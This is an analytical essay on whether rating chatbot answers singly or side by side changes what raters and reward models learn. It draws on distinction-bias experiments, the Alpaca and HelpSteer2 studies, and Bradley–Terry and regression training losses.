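The explanation builds on the evaluability hypothesis. Someone who sees one sales figure can usually tell whether it is good or bad, but not how good or how bad. In separate evaluation, happiness therefore rises steeply around a reference point, such as zero sales, and is nearly flat elsewhere. People who see several figures can rank them, so the happiness they predict rises steadily across the range. They exaggerate the effect of a difference of degree, such as 80 sales against 160, because people who see only one of those figures are almost as happy with 80 as with 160. This exaggeration is less likely for a difference of kind, such as no sales against some, which people can recognize without a comparison.

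Whether a difference is one of degree or of kind depends on what the person knows. Investment returns of 2% and 20% are both gains, but an investor who knows that the average is 11% sees the first as a bad result and the second as a good one. Familiarity with a scale can remove the bias. When Hsee and Zhang repeated the poem study with a professor's grades from A to D in place of sales, students gave almost the same ratings whether they saw one grade or all four. Hsee and Zhang regard grades as an exception because people know few other scales so well.

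The ratings may exaggerate the bias. A person rating four outcomes on a nine-point scale may spread the ratings out just to show that the outcomes differ, and the students' predictions for the poem book did cover most of the scale. This is less of a concern in the chocolate study because most people also chose the package with the larger chocolate, and that choice didn't involve a rating scale.

Anvari, Olsen and colleagues (2021), in *Misprediction of affective outcomes due to different evaluation modes*, repeated the poem and word studies with 824 people recruited on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The poem study replicated, as people who compared sales figures again exaggerated the differences between 80, 160 and 240 copies but not the difference between 0 and 80. The word study did not replicate, because people who compared the tasks did not consistently exaggerate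 the effect of a longer list. However, participants in the replication copied and pasted the words instead of reading them, and pasting 25 words may be more tedious than pasting 10, whatever the words are.

Anvari and colleagues call this mixed support, and theirs is the only replication listed in FORRT's *Distinction Bias*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies. The result that replicated was about how people imagined they would feel about hypothetical sales. The replication did not include the chocolate study, which is more relevant to raters who choose for users. Hsee and Zhang report the same pattern in another of their own experiments. People preferred a softer noise with a picture of an ugly adult to a louder noise with a picture of a cute baby, but were happier when they experienced the louder noise with the baby picture.

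### When the alternative stays in view

A chatbot user may know of alternatives even while reading a single answer. Morewedge, Gilbert and colleagues (2010), in *Consuming experience*, studied a similar situation with potato chips. Harvard students either ate chips or imagined eating them, then marked their enjoyment on a 143-millimetre line. In one experiment, five other foods sat in a corner of the room, and the experimenter never mentioned them. They were either foods that students generally like more than chips, such as chocolate bars, or foods that they like less, such as canned sardines.

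Students who imagined eating the chips expected to enjoy them much more near the worse foods (90 mm) than near the better ones (56 mm). Those who ate them rated them 72 mm and 82 mm, respectively, which was not a reliable difference. The same thing happened when students ate chocolate or sardines just before the chips, or just after.

Morewedge and colleagues suggest that comparing takes attention, and that eating leaves less attention for it than imagining eating does. They tested this by making comparison easier in two ways. In one experiment, students tasted another food before the chips. For some, that food was another brand of chips, which is easier to compare with chips than chocolate is. In the other experiment, students ate chips with uneaten chocolate or sardines nearby, either one chip every 15 seconds, which is roughly their natural pace, or one every 45 seconds. The table gives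 the ratings from students who ate the chips.

| Condition | Better alternative | Worse alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Tasted chocolate or sardines first | 94.9 mm | 92.8 mm |
| Tasted another brand of chips first | 74.9 mm | 98.8 mm |
| Natural pace, chocolate or sardines on the table | 99.8 mm | 88.5 mm |
| Slow pace, chocolate or sardines on the table | 75.3 mm | 107.6 mm |

The alternative affected enjoyment when it was similar to the chips or when people ate slowly. Students who only imagined eating thought the brand of the other chips would hardly matter, but they expected sardines and chocolate to matter whether they ate quickly or slowly.

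The five experiments were small, with roughly 8 to 15 students in each condition. The key result in each accounted for 4% to 17% of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, with a p-value between .026 and .05. Five real effects would usually produce at least one much lower p-value, so the findings need repeating with more people.

### What a gap in reward measures

Gaps between reward scores can mislead even when raters judge well. Take again the two answers that differ only by a spelling mistake, A (correct) and B (misspelled). If 95 of 100 raters pick A, the Bradley–Terry gap is ln(0.95/0.05), or about 2.94. Now suppose one group of users sees only A and gives it an average score of 5.6 out of 7, while another group sees only B and gives it 5.5. These results don't conflict, because almost everyone can agree A is better and still think the difference is trivial.

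If users' scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, a random user who received A has only about a 53% chance of being more satisfied than a random user who received B. An A/B test would need about 1,600 users per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Side-by-side comparison is a very efficient way to find out that A is better, but it gives little information about how much better.

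The formula can be derived by assuming that each rater perceives the true difference in value between the answers plus a random error. If the errors follow a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve, with spread s, then:

gap = (value of A − value of B) / s

A large gap can therefore come from either a large benefit or a small error. The spelling mistake is easy to see, so s is only about 0.03 and a benefit of 0.1 points produces a gap of 2.94.

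Suppose that answer C contains the same spelling mistake but explains a step that B leaves out. Users who see only C give it 6.0, half a point more than B. The explanation takes effort to follow, so only 70% of raters prefer C to B, and the gap is ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85. A reward model that has learned both gaps predicts that 89% of raters would prefer A to C. Best-of-n would return A, though users would be happier with C. Raters who compared A and C directly might well choose C, and enough of those comparisons would correct the model's scores. But no developer can collect every possible comparison, so the reward model has to infer many of them from gaps like these.

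Distinction bias would make this worse, because raters would also overestimate how much the spelling mistake bothers a reader. Counting votes is another problem, because a majority with a weak preference can outvote a minority with a strong one. Hsee and Zhang consider this as an alternative explanation of their chocolate result and think it unlikely there, but it could easily happen with chatbots. Suppose 65% of users would score an answer 0.2 points higher if it contained a joke, and 35% would score it 2 points lower. The joke would win the vote but lower the average score by 0.57 points.

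### Whether "slightly better" helps

Developers can ask raters to grade their preferences with labels such as "slightly better" and "much better". How much this helps depends on how training uses the labels. If the only change is to require a larger gap for pairs labelled "much better", the spelling pair keeps its gap of 2.94, because the raters still agree about it.

Turning the labels into probabilities would help more. Suppose a developer records "slightly better" as a 60% preference and "much better" as a 90% preference. For the spelling pair, all 100 raters choose "slightly better", 95 of them in favor of A, so the average preference for A is 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 59%, and the gap shrinks to 0.36. For the other pair, the 70 raters who prefer C call it much better, and the 30 who prefer B call it slightly better. The average preference for C is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 75%, a gap of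 1.10, so C now correctly scores higher than A.

This repair works only if raters can tell small benefits from large ones, but they also assign the labels in joint evaluation. The students who compared sales of the poem book used a nine-point scale rather than just naming a winner, yet their ratings for 80 and 160 sales still differed by 2.9 points, compared with 0.4 in separate evaluation. They also treated the step from 0 to 80 as the smallest of the three, when it was by far the largest for people who saw only one figure. Hsee and Zhang suspect that a difference of kind can look small when the other options on view are much further apart. If so, a rater who grades several answers at once could undervalue the difference between a useless answer and an adequate one because an excellent answer is also on the screen.

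Graded labels can therefore correct for obvious but trivial differences if raters recognise them as trivial, but not for differences that seem important only because the rater is comparing answers.

Hsee and Zhang suggest a different remedy in their story of a man buying loudspeakers. He compares two models side by side and buys the ugly one because it sounds slightly better, but its looks annoy him so much that he moves it to the basement. They suggest that he should have listened to the models in separate rooms, written down his impression of each, and had a cup of tea in between. Similarly, a rater could score one answer before seeing the other, preferably with a break in between. Hsee and Zhang present their advice as a conjecture, and rating answers this way would make omissions harder to spot. They also recommend side-by-side comparison when the aim is something other than enjoyment,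 such as admitting the college applicants with the most academic potential.

### A user with a task to finish

People eat chocolate for pleasure, but they usually ask a chatbot a question to get something done. Many of the differences that matter to them are differences of kind, such as whether the code runs or whether the form goes through. Users can judge these outcomes by trying one answer, without seeing another. By Hsee and Zhang's reasoning, raters who can see such a difference are unlikely to exaggerate it, and are more likely to exaggerate the value of a third example or a slightly smoother paragraph.

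A small difference between answers can also determine whether an answer is usable for a task. Someone filling in a form with a 250-word limit can use a 240-word summary but not a 260-word one. A rater who doesn't know about the limit would see the two summaries as almost the same.

It is harder to say which mode a user is in when they remember the alternatives. The students who chose their own chocolate had seen both sizes, and Hsee and Zhang think this may explain why size seemed to matter slightly more to them than to students who had seen only one. Still, those who chose to write about a failure and get the large chocolate were less happy (0.09) than those who chose to write about a success (2.61). This is weaker evidence than the comparison between students who didn't choose, because people who prefer to write about a success may differ from the rest in other ways.

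People who use several assistants are probably most like the students who tasted two brands of chips. Different assistants' answers resemble each other much more than chips resemble sardines, so they should be easy to compare. But a user absorbed in fixing a spreadsheet may not think about what another assistant would have written. Morewedge and colleagues warn that eating may take up more attention than other experiences, and they leave it to further research to establish whether their findings apply outside food.

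Experience with several assistants might also teach users what a good answer looks like, much as students know what a good grade is. If so, side-by-side ratings should predict these users' satisfaction better than that of first-time chatbot users. A developer could test this by asking users which other assistants they have tried and checking the predictions separately for experienced and first-time users.

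## The same AI answers rated singly and in pairs

The experiments with dictionaries and chocolate don't show whether people also judge AI answers differently when rating them singly and in pairs. Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023), in *Peering Through Preferences*, ran an early test of this with Alpaca-7B, a small model far weaker than today's assistants. The model wrote five short answers to each of about 5,200 instructions. For the human part of the study, Bansal and colleagues drew 500 pairs of these answers, each pair answering the same instruction.

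Twenty-six people from Mechanical Turk judged the answers. Half scored one answer at a time from 1 to 7. The other half saw two answers together and either picked the better one or called them equal, an option they were told to use sparingly. Both groups had the same guidelines, which included considering accuracy, coherence and harmlessness as well as their own impression. Four people judged each item, and the analysis combined three of the four judgements. The two groups therefore differed in how many answers they saw at once, how they recorded their judgements and who the raters were.

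To compare the methods, Bansal and colleagues turned the scores into picks. The answer with the higher score won, and equal scores counted as a tie. The table gives the results as percentages of the 500 pairs.

| | Comparison: equal | Comparison: answer 1 | Comparison: answer 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Single scores: equal** | 13.3 | 12.4 | 15.1 | 40.8 |
| **Single scores: answer 1** | 8.2 | 13.1 | 7.8 | 29.1 |
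| **Single scores: answer 2** | 9.3 | 6.4 | 14.2 | 30.0 |
| **Total** | 30.9 | 32.0 | 37.1 | 100 |

The methods agree in the three cells on the diagonal, which add up to 40.6%, so they disagree on about 59% of pairs. (In their introduction, Bansal and colleagues give 58% for humans and 59.4% for GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that judged answers in the same two ways. Their tables have these figures the other way round.)

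### Ties and opposite picks

Most of that 59% comes from ties. In 45.0% of pairs, one method produced a tie and the other picked a winner. Both methods picked a winner in only 41.5% of pairs, or about 207, and they picked opposite winners in 34% of those (14.2% of all pairs). Two methods that picked at random would disagree half the time. With so few pairs, the 34% has a margin of error of six to seven points.

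The number of ties depends heavily on the scale. Raters scored about four in five answers above 4 and gave many the maximum of 7. Two answers that both score 7 are tied, even if someone who saw them together would clearly prefer one. Rounding adds more ties. Bansal and colleagues average three people's scores in their worked examples and round the result to a whole number, so 4.67 and 5.33 both become 5. A scale from 1 to 100 would have produced fewer ties from the same opinions, and a different headline figure.

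The 34% is therefore the more useful number for developers, because training on raters' choices harms users mainly when users have the opposite preferences.

### Scoring two answers side by side

In an appendix, Bansal and colleagues report a third way of collecting judgements, in which raters saw both answers together but gave each a score from 1 to 7. In 58% of 500 pairs, the picks based on these scores differed from the picks based on scores given to answers shown alone.

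In this test, raters scored answers on the same scale whether they saw them singly or in pairs. The disagreement between single and paired ratings barely changed from the original comparison, in which raters chose between paired answers, so the switch from scoring to choosing probably did not cause most of it. Bansal and colleagues suggest that raters attend to different qualities when they see two answers together.

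The test makes the response format an unlikely main cause, but it can't separate the effect of rating answers singly or in pairs from raters' ordinary inconsistency. Bansal and colleagues did not have a second group repeat the single scoring to measure that inconsistency. They also don't separate the 58% into ties and opposite picks.

### How much is noise

Agreement between raters gives a rough measure of noise in the comparisons. Bansal and colleagues checked one rater's comparison of each pair against the majority view of three others. They gave a full point for a match and half a point when only the rater or only the majority called the pair equal. Agreement by this measure was 62.7%.

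Applying the same rule to the table above gives 63.1% agreement, with 40.6 points from the matches and half of 45.0 from the pairs with one tie. So the people who scored answers singly agreed with the people who compared them about as well as one comparing rater agreed with three others.

That comparison makes the two modes look a little more consistent with each other than they are, because three raters together are steadier than one. Suppose each rater has a 71% chance of picking the better of two answers. One rater would then match the majority of three others 62% of the time, close to the figure that Bansal and colleagues found. Two separate majorities would match 68% of the time, so the modes would agree about that often if raters were equally noisy in both and noise were the only cause of disagreement. In the data, they agreed 63% of the time. The difference in mode could account for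 the gap of about five points, but the margin of error is about as large.

The scores were noisy too. One rater's score differed from the rounded average of three others by 1.08 points on average. When the two methods picked opposite winners, the average gap between the two answers' scores was 1.28 points, only slightly larger than that difference between raters. The average gap was 1.58 points when the methods picked the same winner. People who compared the answers side by side also disagreed with each other more on the pairs where the methods picked opposite winners. Bansal and colleagues conclude that the answers in these pairs were close in quality, which may have let raters choose based on secondary qualities. Chance is also more likely to determine the winner when answers are close in quality.

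Bansal and colleagues found that the disagreement rate hardly changed (a standard deviation of 1.6 points) when they combined different sets of three of the four raters. They call their result robust for this reason, but purely random ratings could also produce a stable rate, just as two coins land on different sides about half the time however often you toss them.

Single scores can vary even when the same person rates the same answer again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, searched PRISM, a collection of chatbot conversations with human scores, for cases where someone had scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. They found 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues attributed 25 of the 44 cases to people having no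 real opinion to report. They think that in another 14, people formed an opinion on the spot from whatever seemed important at the time. For example, one person scored a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 one time and 54 another, perhaps because it could seem either balanced or evasive.

The 44 cases were selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common the problem is. In a broader set of 683 pairs of very similar prompts, 20% of the scores differed by 15 points or more. The 44 cases were matched only by prompt, answer and model, so the person might have seen different rival answers each time.

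Averaging doesn't always remove this kind of noise. In a second dataset, of harm scores for prompts, the less consistent raters gave scores about 13 points lower than the more consistent ones. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. These raters scored prompts rather than a model's answers, but raters who are both careless and lenient would distort average ratings of answers in the same way.

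### What the raters said

Raters' reasons might show whether they looked for different things when scoring single answers than when comparing pairs, which the overall disagreement rate can't show. For 50 of the instructions, Bansal and colleagues asked three raters per item to explain their judgements, again with separate groups for scoring and comparing.

One instruction was to write a fill-in-the-blank question of 15 to 30 words that named each of two characters only once. Both answers broke the rules. The first was a short question with no blank, and the second was a rambling story about sharing an orange that revealed the solution. People who scored the answers singly gave the first 4, 4 and 5, and the second 2, 1 and 2. They explained the low scores by listing broken rules. Two of the three people who compared the answers preferred the second. One of them liked that it turned the task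 into a riddle and found the first boring.

A flaw that both answers share lowers both scores when each is rated alone, but gives raters no reason to choose either in a comparison. Raters who compared the answers may therefore have chosen based on how lively each one was. The instruction also listed the rules, so raters who saw only one answer could still check whether it followed them. Under the evaluability hypothesis, rule-breaking should then matter a lot when answers are rated separately, as it did here.

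The direction of any general effect is much less certain. Bansal and colleagues write in their abstract that people score denser answers higher but prefer accuracy when comparing pairs. In this example, however, the raters who compared answers chose the denser one, while those who scored answers singly marked it down. The preferred and rejected answers both averaged 49.5 words, and longer answers didn't get higher scores, although the limit on answer length left little room for length to have an effect.

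Another of their examples looks like noise. One answer to a writing task received scores of 6, 7 and 5, and the other received 7, 6 and 7. The averages were 6.0 and 6.67, which rounded to a one-point win for the second answer, but the raters who compared the answers favoured the first by two votes to one. The methods would have agreed if one of those two votes had gone the other way. In a third example, one answer to a simple factual question was right and the other was wrong. Both methods picked the right one, and the gap in scores was very large. This fits Hsee and Zhang's view that people can recognise a difference in kind without a comparison.

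### Which mode gives steadier judgements

Noise would be less of a worry if either single or paired ratings produced less of it than the other. The closest check used paintings instead of AI answers. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, asked 15 specialists in Chinese art to judge 150 paintings, with five specialists for each of three kinds of painting. The specialists first scored paintings singly from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as composition and colour. After two days' rest, they compared pairs of the same paintings on the same qualities.

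Zhao and colleagues turned the scores into picks, as Bansal and colleagues had done, and measured how often the five specialists agreed on each pair. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 when people agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Agreement among five specialists | Comparing pairs | Scoring singly |
|---|---|---|
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.373 | 0.306 |
| All five agree | 42.4% | 28.7% |
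| At least four agree | 65.6% | 52.7% |

Comparisons were more consistent than single ratings, partly because people use a rating scale differently. Specialists' average scores ranged from 2.30 to 3.65, and the share of scores each gave at either end of the scale ranged from 10% to 81%. A strict judge and a lenient one can still agree about which of two paintings is better. Even experts agreed only moderately in their comparisons, but specialists who saw the same pair twice gave the same verdict 78% to 93% of the time, so much of the disagreement probably reflected real differences of opinion.

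The design has some weaknesses. The specialists always scored the paintings before comparing them, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this familiarity may have helped. While scoring, the specialists could also look at example paintings for each level of the scale, but most chatbot users have no such examples. The comparisons took about 108 hours and the scoring took 7, so a developer with a fixed budget could collect many more scores and average them.

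More consistent ratings don't necessarily predict users' satisfaction better. Noisy ratings can't predict it well, but even when raters comparing answers side by side agree closely, they may be noticing things a user wouldn't.

### Changing only the mode

Machine translation is a better test of the rating mode itself, because professionals can check a translation against its source text. Song, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment*, had the same three professional translators judge each translation in three ways. In the first, they saw one translation and marked the type and seriousness of its errors, which determined its score. In the second, they marked errors the same way but saw two translations side by side. In the third, they saw two translations and only said which was better, and whether it was much better.

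The first two methods differ only in mode, and the last two differ only in response. The table shows how often each pair of methods produced the same verdict on two translations of a passage, counting a tie as a verdict.

| What changed between the methods | Chinese to English | English to German |
|---|---|---|
| Only the mode | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| Only the response | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| Both | 56.8% | 54.0% |

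Switching between scores and choices lowered agreement about as much as switching between single and side-by-side judging, and changing both lowered it further. A study that compares single scores with pairwise choices, as the main test of Alpaca's answers did, will therefore tend to overstate the effect of judging side by side. The same people used every method, so differences between raters can't explain the disagreement, but each rater's own inconsistency could, because nobody repeated a method to measure it. The translators' standards may also have changed between the single judgements in 2023 and the side-by-side ones in 2024.

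The translators agreed with one another slightly more when they rated two versions side by side than when they rated one at a time. Song and colleagues measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Alpha rose from 0.22 to 0.25 for Chinese and from 0.23 to 0.36 for German. When translators only chose the better version, it was 0.24 for both languages.

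One source of noise in the single ratings was that translators treated identical mistakes inconsistently. When the same error appeared in two Chinese-to-English translations, they marked the same words in both only 27% of the time if they saw the translations separately, compared with 68% if they saw them side by side. Under single rating, one translation could therefore lose points for an error that went unmarked in the other.

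This also explains why the translators found more ties when they worked side by side, contrary to distinction bias. The share of tied passages rose from 7% when they marked errors singly to 17% side by side for Chinese, and from 7% to 12% for German. Across the study's ten pairs of translation systems, the average gap between the two systems' scores was 0.14 standardised points in both modes, though standardising the scores could have hidden some widening. Marking individual errors probably also leaves less room to exaggerate differences than giving an overall impression.

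The translators marked a larger number of serious accuracy errors in the Chinese translations when they compared two versions side by side. Part of the increase came from putting the same errors in a different category, but a check of 50 passages found many accuracy errors that the translators had not marked when they rated each version singly. The German translations showed no such increase. These results partly support the expectation that raters notice accuracy problems more easily when a second version contradicts the first.

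Despite the disagreement over individual passages, the two error-marking methods favoured the same system in all ten pairs. The simple choice favoured the other system in one pair, by a margin small enough to be chance. *Measuring Scalar Constructs in Social Science with LLMs* (2025) reports a similar result for social science texts. In one dataset, the ranking of texts by experts' direct scores correlated at 0.85 with the ranking by people's pairwise choices. Averages over many items can agree well even when the two modes often disagree about a single item. The mode therefore matters less to a developer who wants to know which of two systems is better overall than to one deciding which of two answers to show a particular user.

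### Students judge a cheaper chatbot

In a small survey, Cheema, Aamir and colleagues (2025) had students rate chatbot answers both singly and in pairs. Their paper, *TweakLLM*, describes a system meant to save money by reusing old answers. When a new question resembles an earlier one, a small model adapts the answer that a large model, GPT-4o, gave before. The survey asked whether these adapted answers were as good as fresh ones from GPT-4o.

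Each student saw nine questions. For three, the student saw both answers and picked one or called them equal. For the other six, the student saw only one answer and said whether it would be satisfactory. After Cheema and colleagues removed students who finished in under 45 seconds, 175 remained.

Students found the two kinds of answer about equally satisfactory when they saw them singly. Where the new question was closest to the old one, they rated 82.6% of the adapted answers satisfactory, against 77.4% of the large model's. The design implies that each percentage comes from about 175 judgements, so the five-point gap could easily be chance. In the side-by-side questions, the large model's answer received 213 votes, and the adapted answer and "equal" received 274 combined.

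Cheema and colleagues take both results as evidence that the adapted answers hold up. But the side-by-side total of 274 votes combines ties with wins for the small model. If 174 of those votes were ties, the large model would have won by 213 to 100, which would mean that students preferred it when comparing but were about as satisfied with either answer alone. If only 40 were ties, the small model would have won by 234 to 213, and students would have shown no such preference for the large model.

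The yes-or-no question makes a null result more likely. Roughly four answers in five were already satisfactory, and a good answer and an excellent one both count as a yes. Cheema and colleagues also told both models to answer briefly, which removes some of the extra detail that people might notice in a comparison. The questions came from a public dataset, so the students had no use for the answers.

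### Choosing the best of 64 answers

Bansal and colleagues then tested whether the method of collecting judgements affects a system's answers. They trained one reward model on single ratings and another on comparisons. For each instruction, each reward model chose the answer it scored highest from 64 written by Alpaca-7B (best-of-n selection). People judged the chosen answers to 553 new instructions against answers from text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

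In pairwise judging, people saw both answers and picked one. Answers chosen at random from the 64 had a win rate of 33.9%, with ties counting as half a win. The selector trained on ratings raised it to 39.2%, and the one trained on comparisons raised it to 45.1%. In single judging, people scored one answer at a time, and an answer won if it scored higher than the other answer. The table shows the gains over random choice in percentage points.

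| How people judged | Selector trained on ratings | Selector trained on comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 5.3 | 11.2 |
| Single answers | 5.0 | 4.3 |

Training on comparisons looks twice as effective when people judge answers in pairs, but has no advantage when they judge them one at a time. The second row is more relevant to someone who will see only one answer. If the pattern is real, a developer who tested only in pairs would have credited the comparison data with a benefit that people didn't report when they saw each answer by itself.

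The evidence for this pattern is weak. Only one person made each judgement, and a win rate over 553 instructions has a margin of error of three to four points. The selector trained on comparisons led by 5.9 points in pairs and trailed by 0.7 points in single ratings, a shift of 6.6 points. If the judgements are treated as independent, the margin of error on that shift is roughly seven or eight points.

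Single ratings would also make any advantage look smaller. They produce more ties, which pull win rates towards 50%. They also add noise, because a lenient person may score one answer and a strict person the other. Both problems should shrink the two gains in about the same proportion, so the selector trained on comparisons should have kept roughly its two-to-one lead. That lead vanished, but the margins of error are wide enough that this could be due to chance.

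Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern in three further experiments, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. In the first, they used a different reward model. In the second, they trained Alpaca on the selected answers instead of choosing among 64. In the third, they converted the single ratings into pairs so that both reward models could learn through the same formula. Under single ratings, the model trained on converted ratings had a win rate of 46%, against 42% for the one trained on comparisons. Under pairwise judging, its win rate was 45%, against 47.3%. The training formula is therefore unlikely to explain the difference.

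However, GPT-3.5 supplied all the training labels, for the human-judged experiment as well as these three. It gave about 24,600 ratings and 46,500 comparisons, but roughly half the comparisons were ties and were not used in training. When the same model provides the labels and judges the results, a selector trained on its comparisons may do well in pairs simply because it has learned that model's tendencies. The human-judged experiment avoids this circularity, but it still tests what a reward model learns from GPT-3.5, which may rate and compare answers differently from people. A study would have to train both selectors on human labels and have new people judge the chosen answers one at a time to find out whether human raters' side-by-side judgements mislead a reward model.

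## Reward models trained on ratings and on comparisons

The reward models in the Alpaca experiments learned from GPT-3.5's judgements, so the experiments couldn't show what reward models learn from people. NVIDIA has published both human ratings and human comparisons of the same answers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, released ratings of 21,362 answers, with two answers to each of 10,681 prompts. Most of the prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared online. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, added comparisons of the same answers and trained reward models on each kind of label.

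### Ratings with both answers in view

Each rater received a prompt and two answers. Raters first scored each answer from 0 to 4 on five qualities, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, then chose the better one and said whether it was slightly better, better or much better. They couldn't declare a tie, but they could say that neither answer was valid.

The ratings came from joint evaluation, because Wang and colleagues had the same person score both answers in succession. They wanted the scores to reflect the difference between the answers, so a much better answer should get a much higher helpfulness score. Some raters may have scored the first answer before reading the second, as Hsee and Zhang recommend for loudspeakers, but they had both answers from the start.

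Raters saw both answers together whether they were scoring or choosing. The data can therefore show whether scores or choices train a better reward model, but not whether seeing the answers together makes the model less accurate.

In NVIDIA's data, the difference between two answers' helpfulness scores had a correlation of 0.90 with the strength of the preference. The two kinds of label agree this closely partly because raters had just scored both answers when they chose between them, and because Wang and colleagues used only the three most similar preferences for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest disagreement. In the Alpaca study, where separate groups scored and compared the answers, the two methods gave the same verdict on only 41% of pairs.

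Even so, when two answers had the same helpfulness score, raters consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases, so a five-step scale is too coarse to show some differences that people can see.

### What each model learns to predict

The ratings train a reward model by regression, which means that it learns to predict the score itself. For each answer, the loss is the squared error:

loss = (predicted score − raters' score)²

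Suppose raters gave two answers scores of 3 and 1. A model that predicts 13 and 11 has a regression loss of 100 on each answer. Its Bradley–Terry loss is only 0.13, the same as if it had predicted 3 and 1, because the gap is 2 in both cases. Regression therefore fixes the zero point of the scale, which comparisons leave undetermined. Wang and colleagues point out that under regression, an answer that scores 4 should be better than an answer to another prompt that scores 2, but under Bradley–Terry it may not be.

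Wang and colleagues tried three versions of the Bradley–Terry loss. The regular version ignores how strong the preference is. The other two use a strength m, which is 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better":

margin loss = −log(1 / (1 + exp(−(gap − m))))

scaled loss = −m × log(1 / (1 + exp(−gap)))

The gap is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's score. The margin loss requires a larger gap for a stronger preference. The scaled loss gives a strong preference more influence, as if a "much better" pair appeared in the data three times. If the model scores a "much better" answer one point above the rejected one, the margin loss is 2.13 even though the order is right, compared with 0.94 for the scaled loss.

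Scaling only partly corrects the earlier spelling example, in which 95% of raters slightly preferred the answer without the mistake. If each rater's label counts separately, the reward gap between those two answers stays at 2.94, because every label has the same weight. In the other pair, 70 raters called the answer with the extra explanation much better and 30 called the other answer slightly better. Scaling gives those votes total weights of 210 and 30, which raises the gap from 0.85 to 1.95. The reward model would still value the correct spelling more than the explanation.

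### A test made of pairs

Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter language model on ratings and on comparisons, then tested the resulting reward models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. A reward model gets a prompt right if it scores the better answer higher.

| Training | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0% |
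| Regular Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | 92.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | 93.7% |

The best model of each kind did about equally well. Small differences in score mean little, because 0.3 points is about nine prompts and because Wang and colleagues saved several versions of each model during training and reported the one that did best on RewardBench. They conclude that the format of the labels matters less than using all the information in them.

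The paper's best method combines ratings and comparisons. It first trains the model to predict helpfulness ratings, then continues training it on the comparisons with the scaled loss. A last step moves the model's weights further in the direction they changed during the second stage, which raises accuracy from 93.7% to 94.1%. When the second stage used comparisons derived from the ratings, accuracy was only 92.9%, so the raters' actual choices seem to contain information that their scores don't. Reversing the two stages gave 92.2%.

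The second stage also removes the fixed scale. The regression model's scores mostly stay between 0 and 4, where 4 means perfectly helpful. On RewardBench, the combined model's scores run from −33.5 to 2.7, and an answer that scores −15 is as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. Wang and colleagues warn that nobody can tell from such a score alone whether an answer is good.

RewardBench can't detect this loss because it checks only the order within each pair. Suppose users rate two answers to one question 4.5 and 4.0 out of 5, and two answers to another question 2.0 and 1.5. A reward model that predicts those scores gets both pairs right. A second model that predicts 1.0 and 0.5 for the first question and 3.0 and 2.5 for the second also gets both pairs right, even though it scores the answers users disliked higher than the ones they liked.

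The benchmark therefore can't show whether ratings or comparisons better predict satisfaction with a single answer. A suitable test would compare a reward model's scores with ratings from people who each saw only one answer. Regression has an advantage in principle because it predicts an absolute rating, but NVIDIA's raters gave those ratings while also looking at another answer. If a decent answer tends to get a 2 beside an excellent one and a 3 alone, the model will underestimate how satisfied people are when they see only the decent answer.

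### The same labels, judged two ways

The language models Wang and colleagues trained hint at how the labels affect people who see one answer, although only machines judged the models' answers. One experiment used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. They trained one copy of the model on the raters' choices and another on pairs derived from the helpfulness ratings, with the higher-scoring answer as the preferred one.

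Versions of GPT-4 judged the results on three benchmarks. MT Bench gives each answer a score out of 10. AlpacaEval and Arena Hard give win rates against another model's answers.

| Model | MT Bench (single scores) | AlpacaEval (pairs) | Arena Hard (pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 8.22 | 38.1% | 55.7% |
| Trained on derived pairs | 8.61 | 32.6% | 47.7% |
| Trained on raters' choices | 8.66 | 40.4% | 52.8% |

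The raters' choices led by 7.8 and 5.1 points when the judge compared two answers, but by only 0.05 points when it scored one. In the best-of-64 experiment with Alpaca, training on comparisons similarly helped in pairwise judging but not in single scoring. Training on the derived pairs raised the single scores but lowered both win rates.

The three benchmarks also use different questions. More than half of Arena Hard involves coding, while AlpacaEval consists mostly of simple requests. Wang and colleagues used MT Bench to choose which version of each model to keep, which may have brought the two single scores closer together. A score of 8.6 out of 10 also leaves little room for a better answer to score higher. The results would be much more informative if the same judge had scored and compared answers to the same questions.

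### Summaries scored from 1 to 7

An older study, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), did have people score the output of a model trained on comparisons. Raters compared about 65,000 pairs of short summaries of Reddit posts, and the study used the method that OpenAI later applied to InstructGPT.

In comparisons, raters preferred the largest model's summaries to those written by the people who wrote the posts about 70% of the time. Raters also scored summaries from 1 to 7 for coverage, accuracy, coherence and overall quality. An overall score of 7 meant the summary was an excellent representation of the post, 4 meant it was okay with room for significant improvement, and 1 meant it was terrible.

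| Source of the summary | Share with an overall score of 7 |
|---|---|
| Model trained on comparisons | 45% |
| Same-sized model trained only to imitate people's summaries | 20% |
| The posts' authors | 23% |

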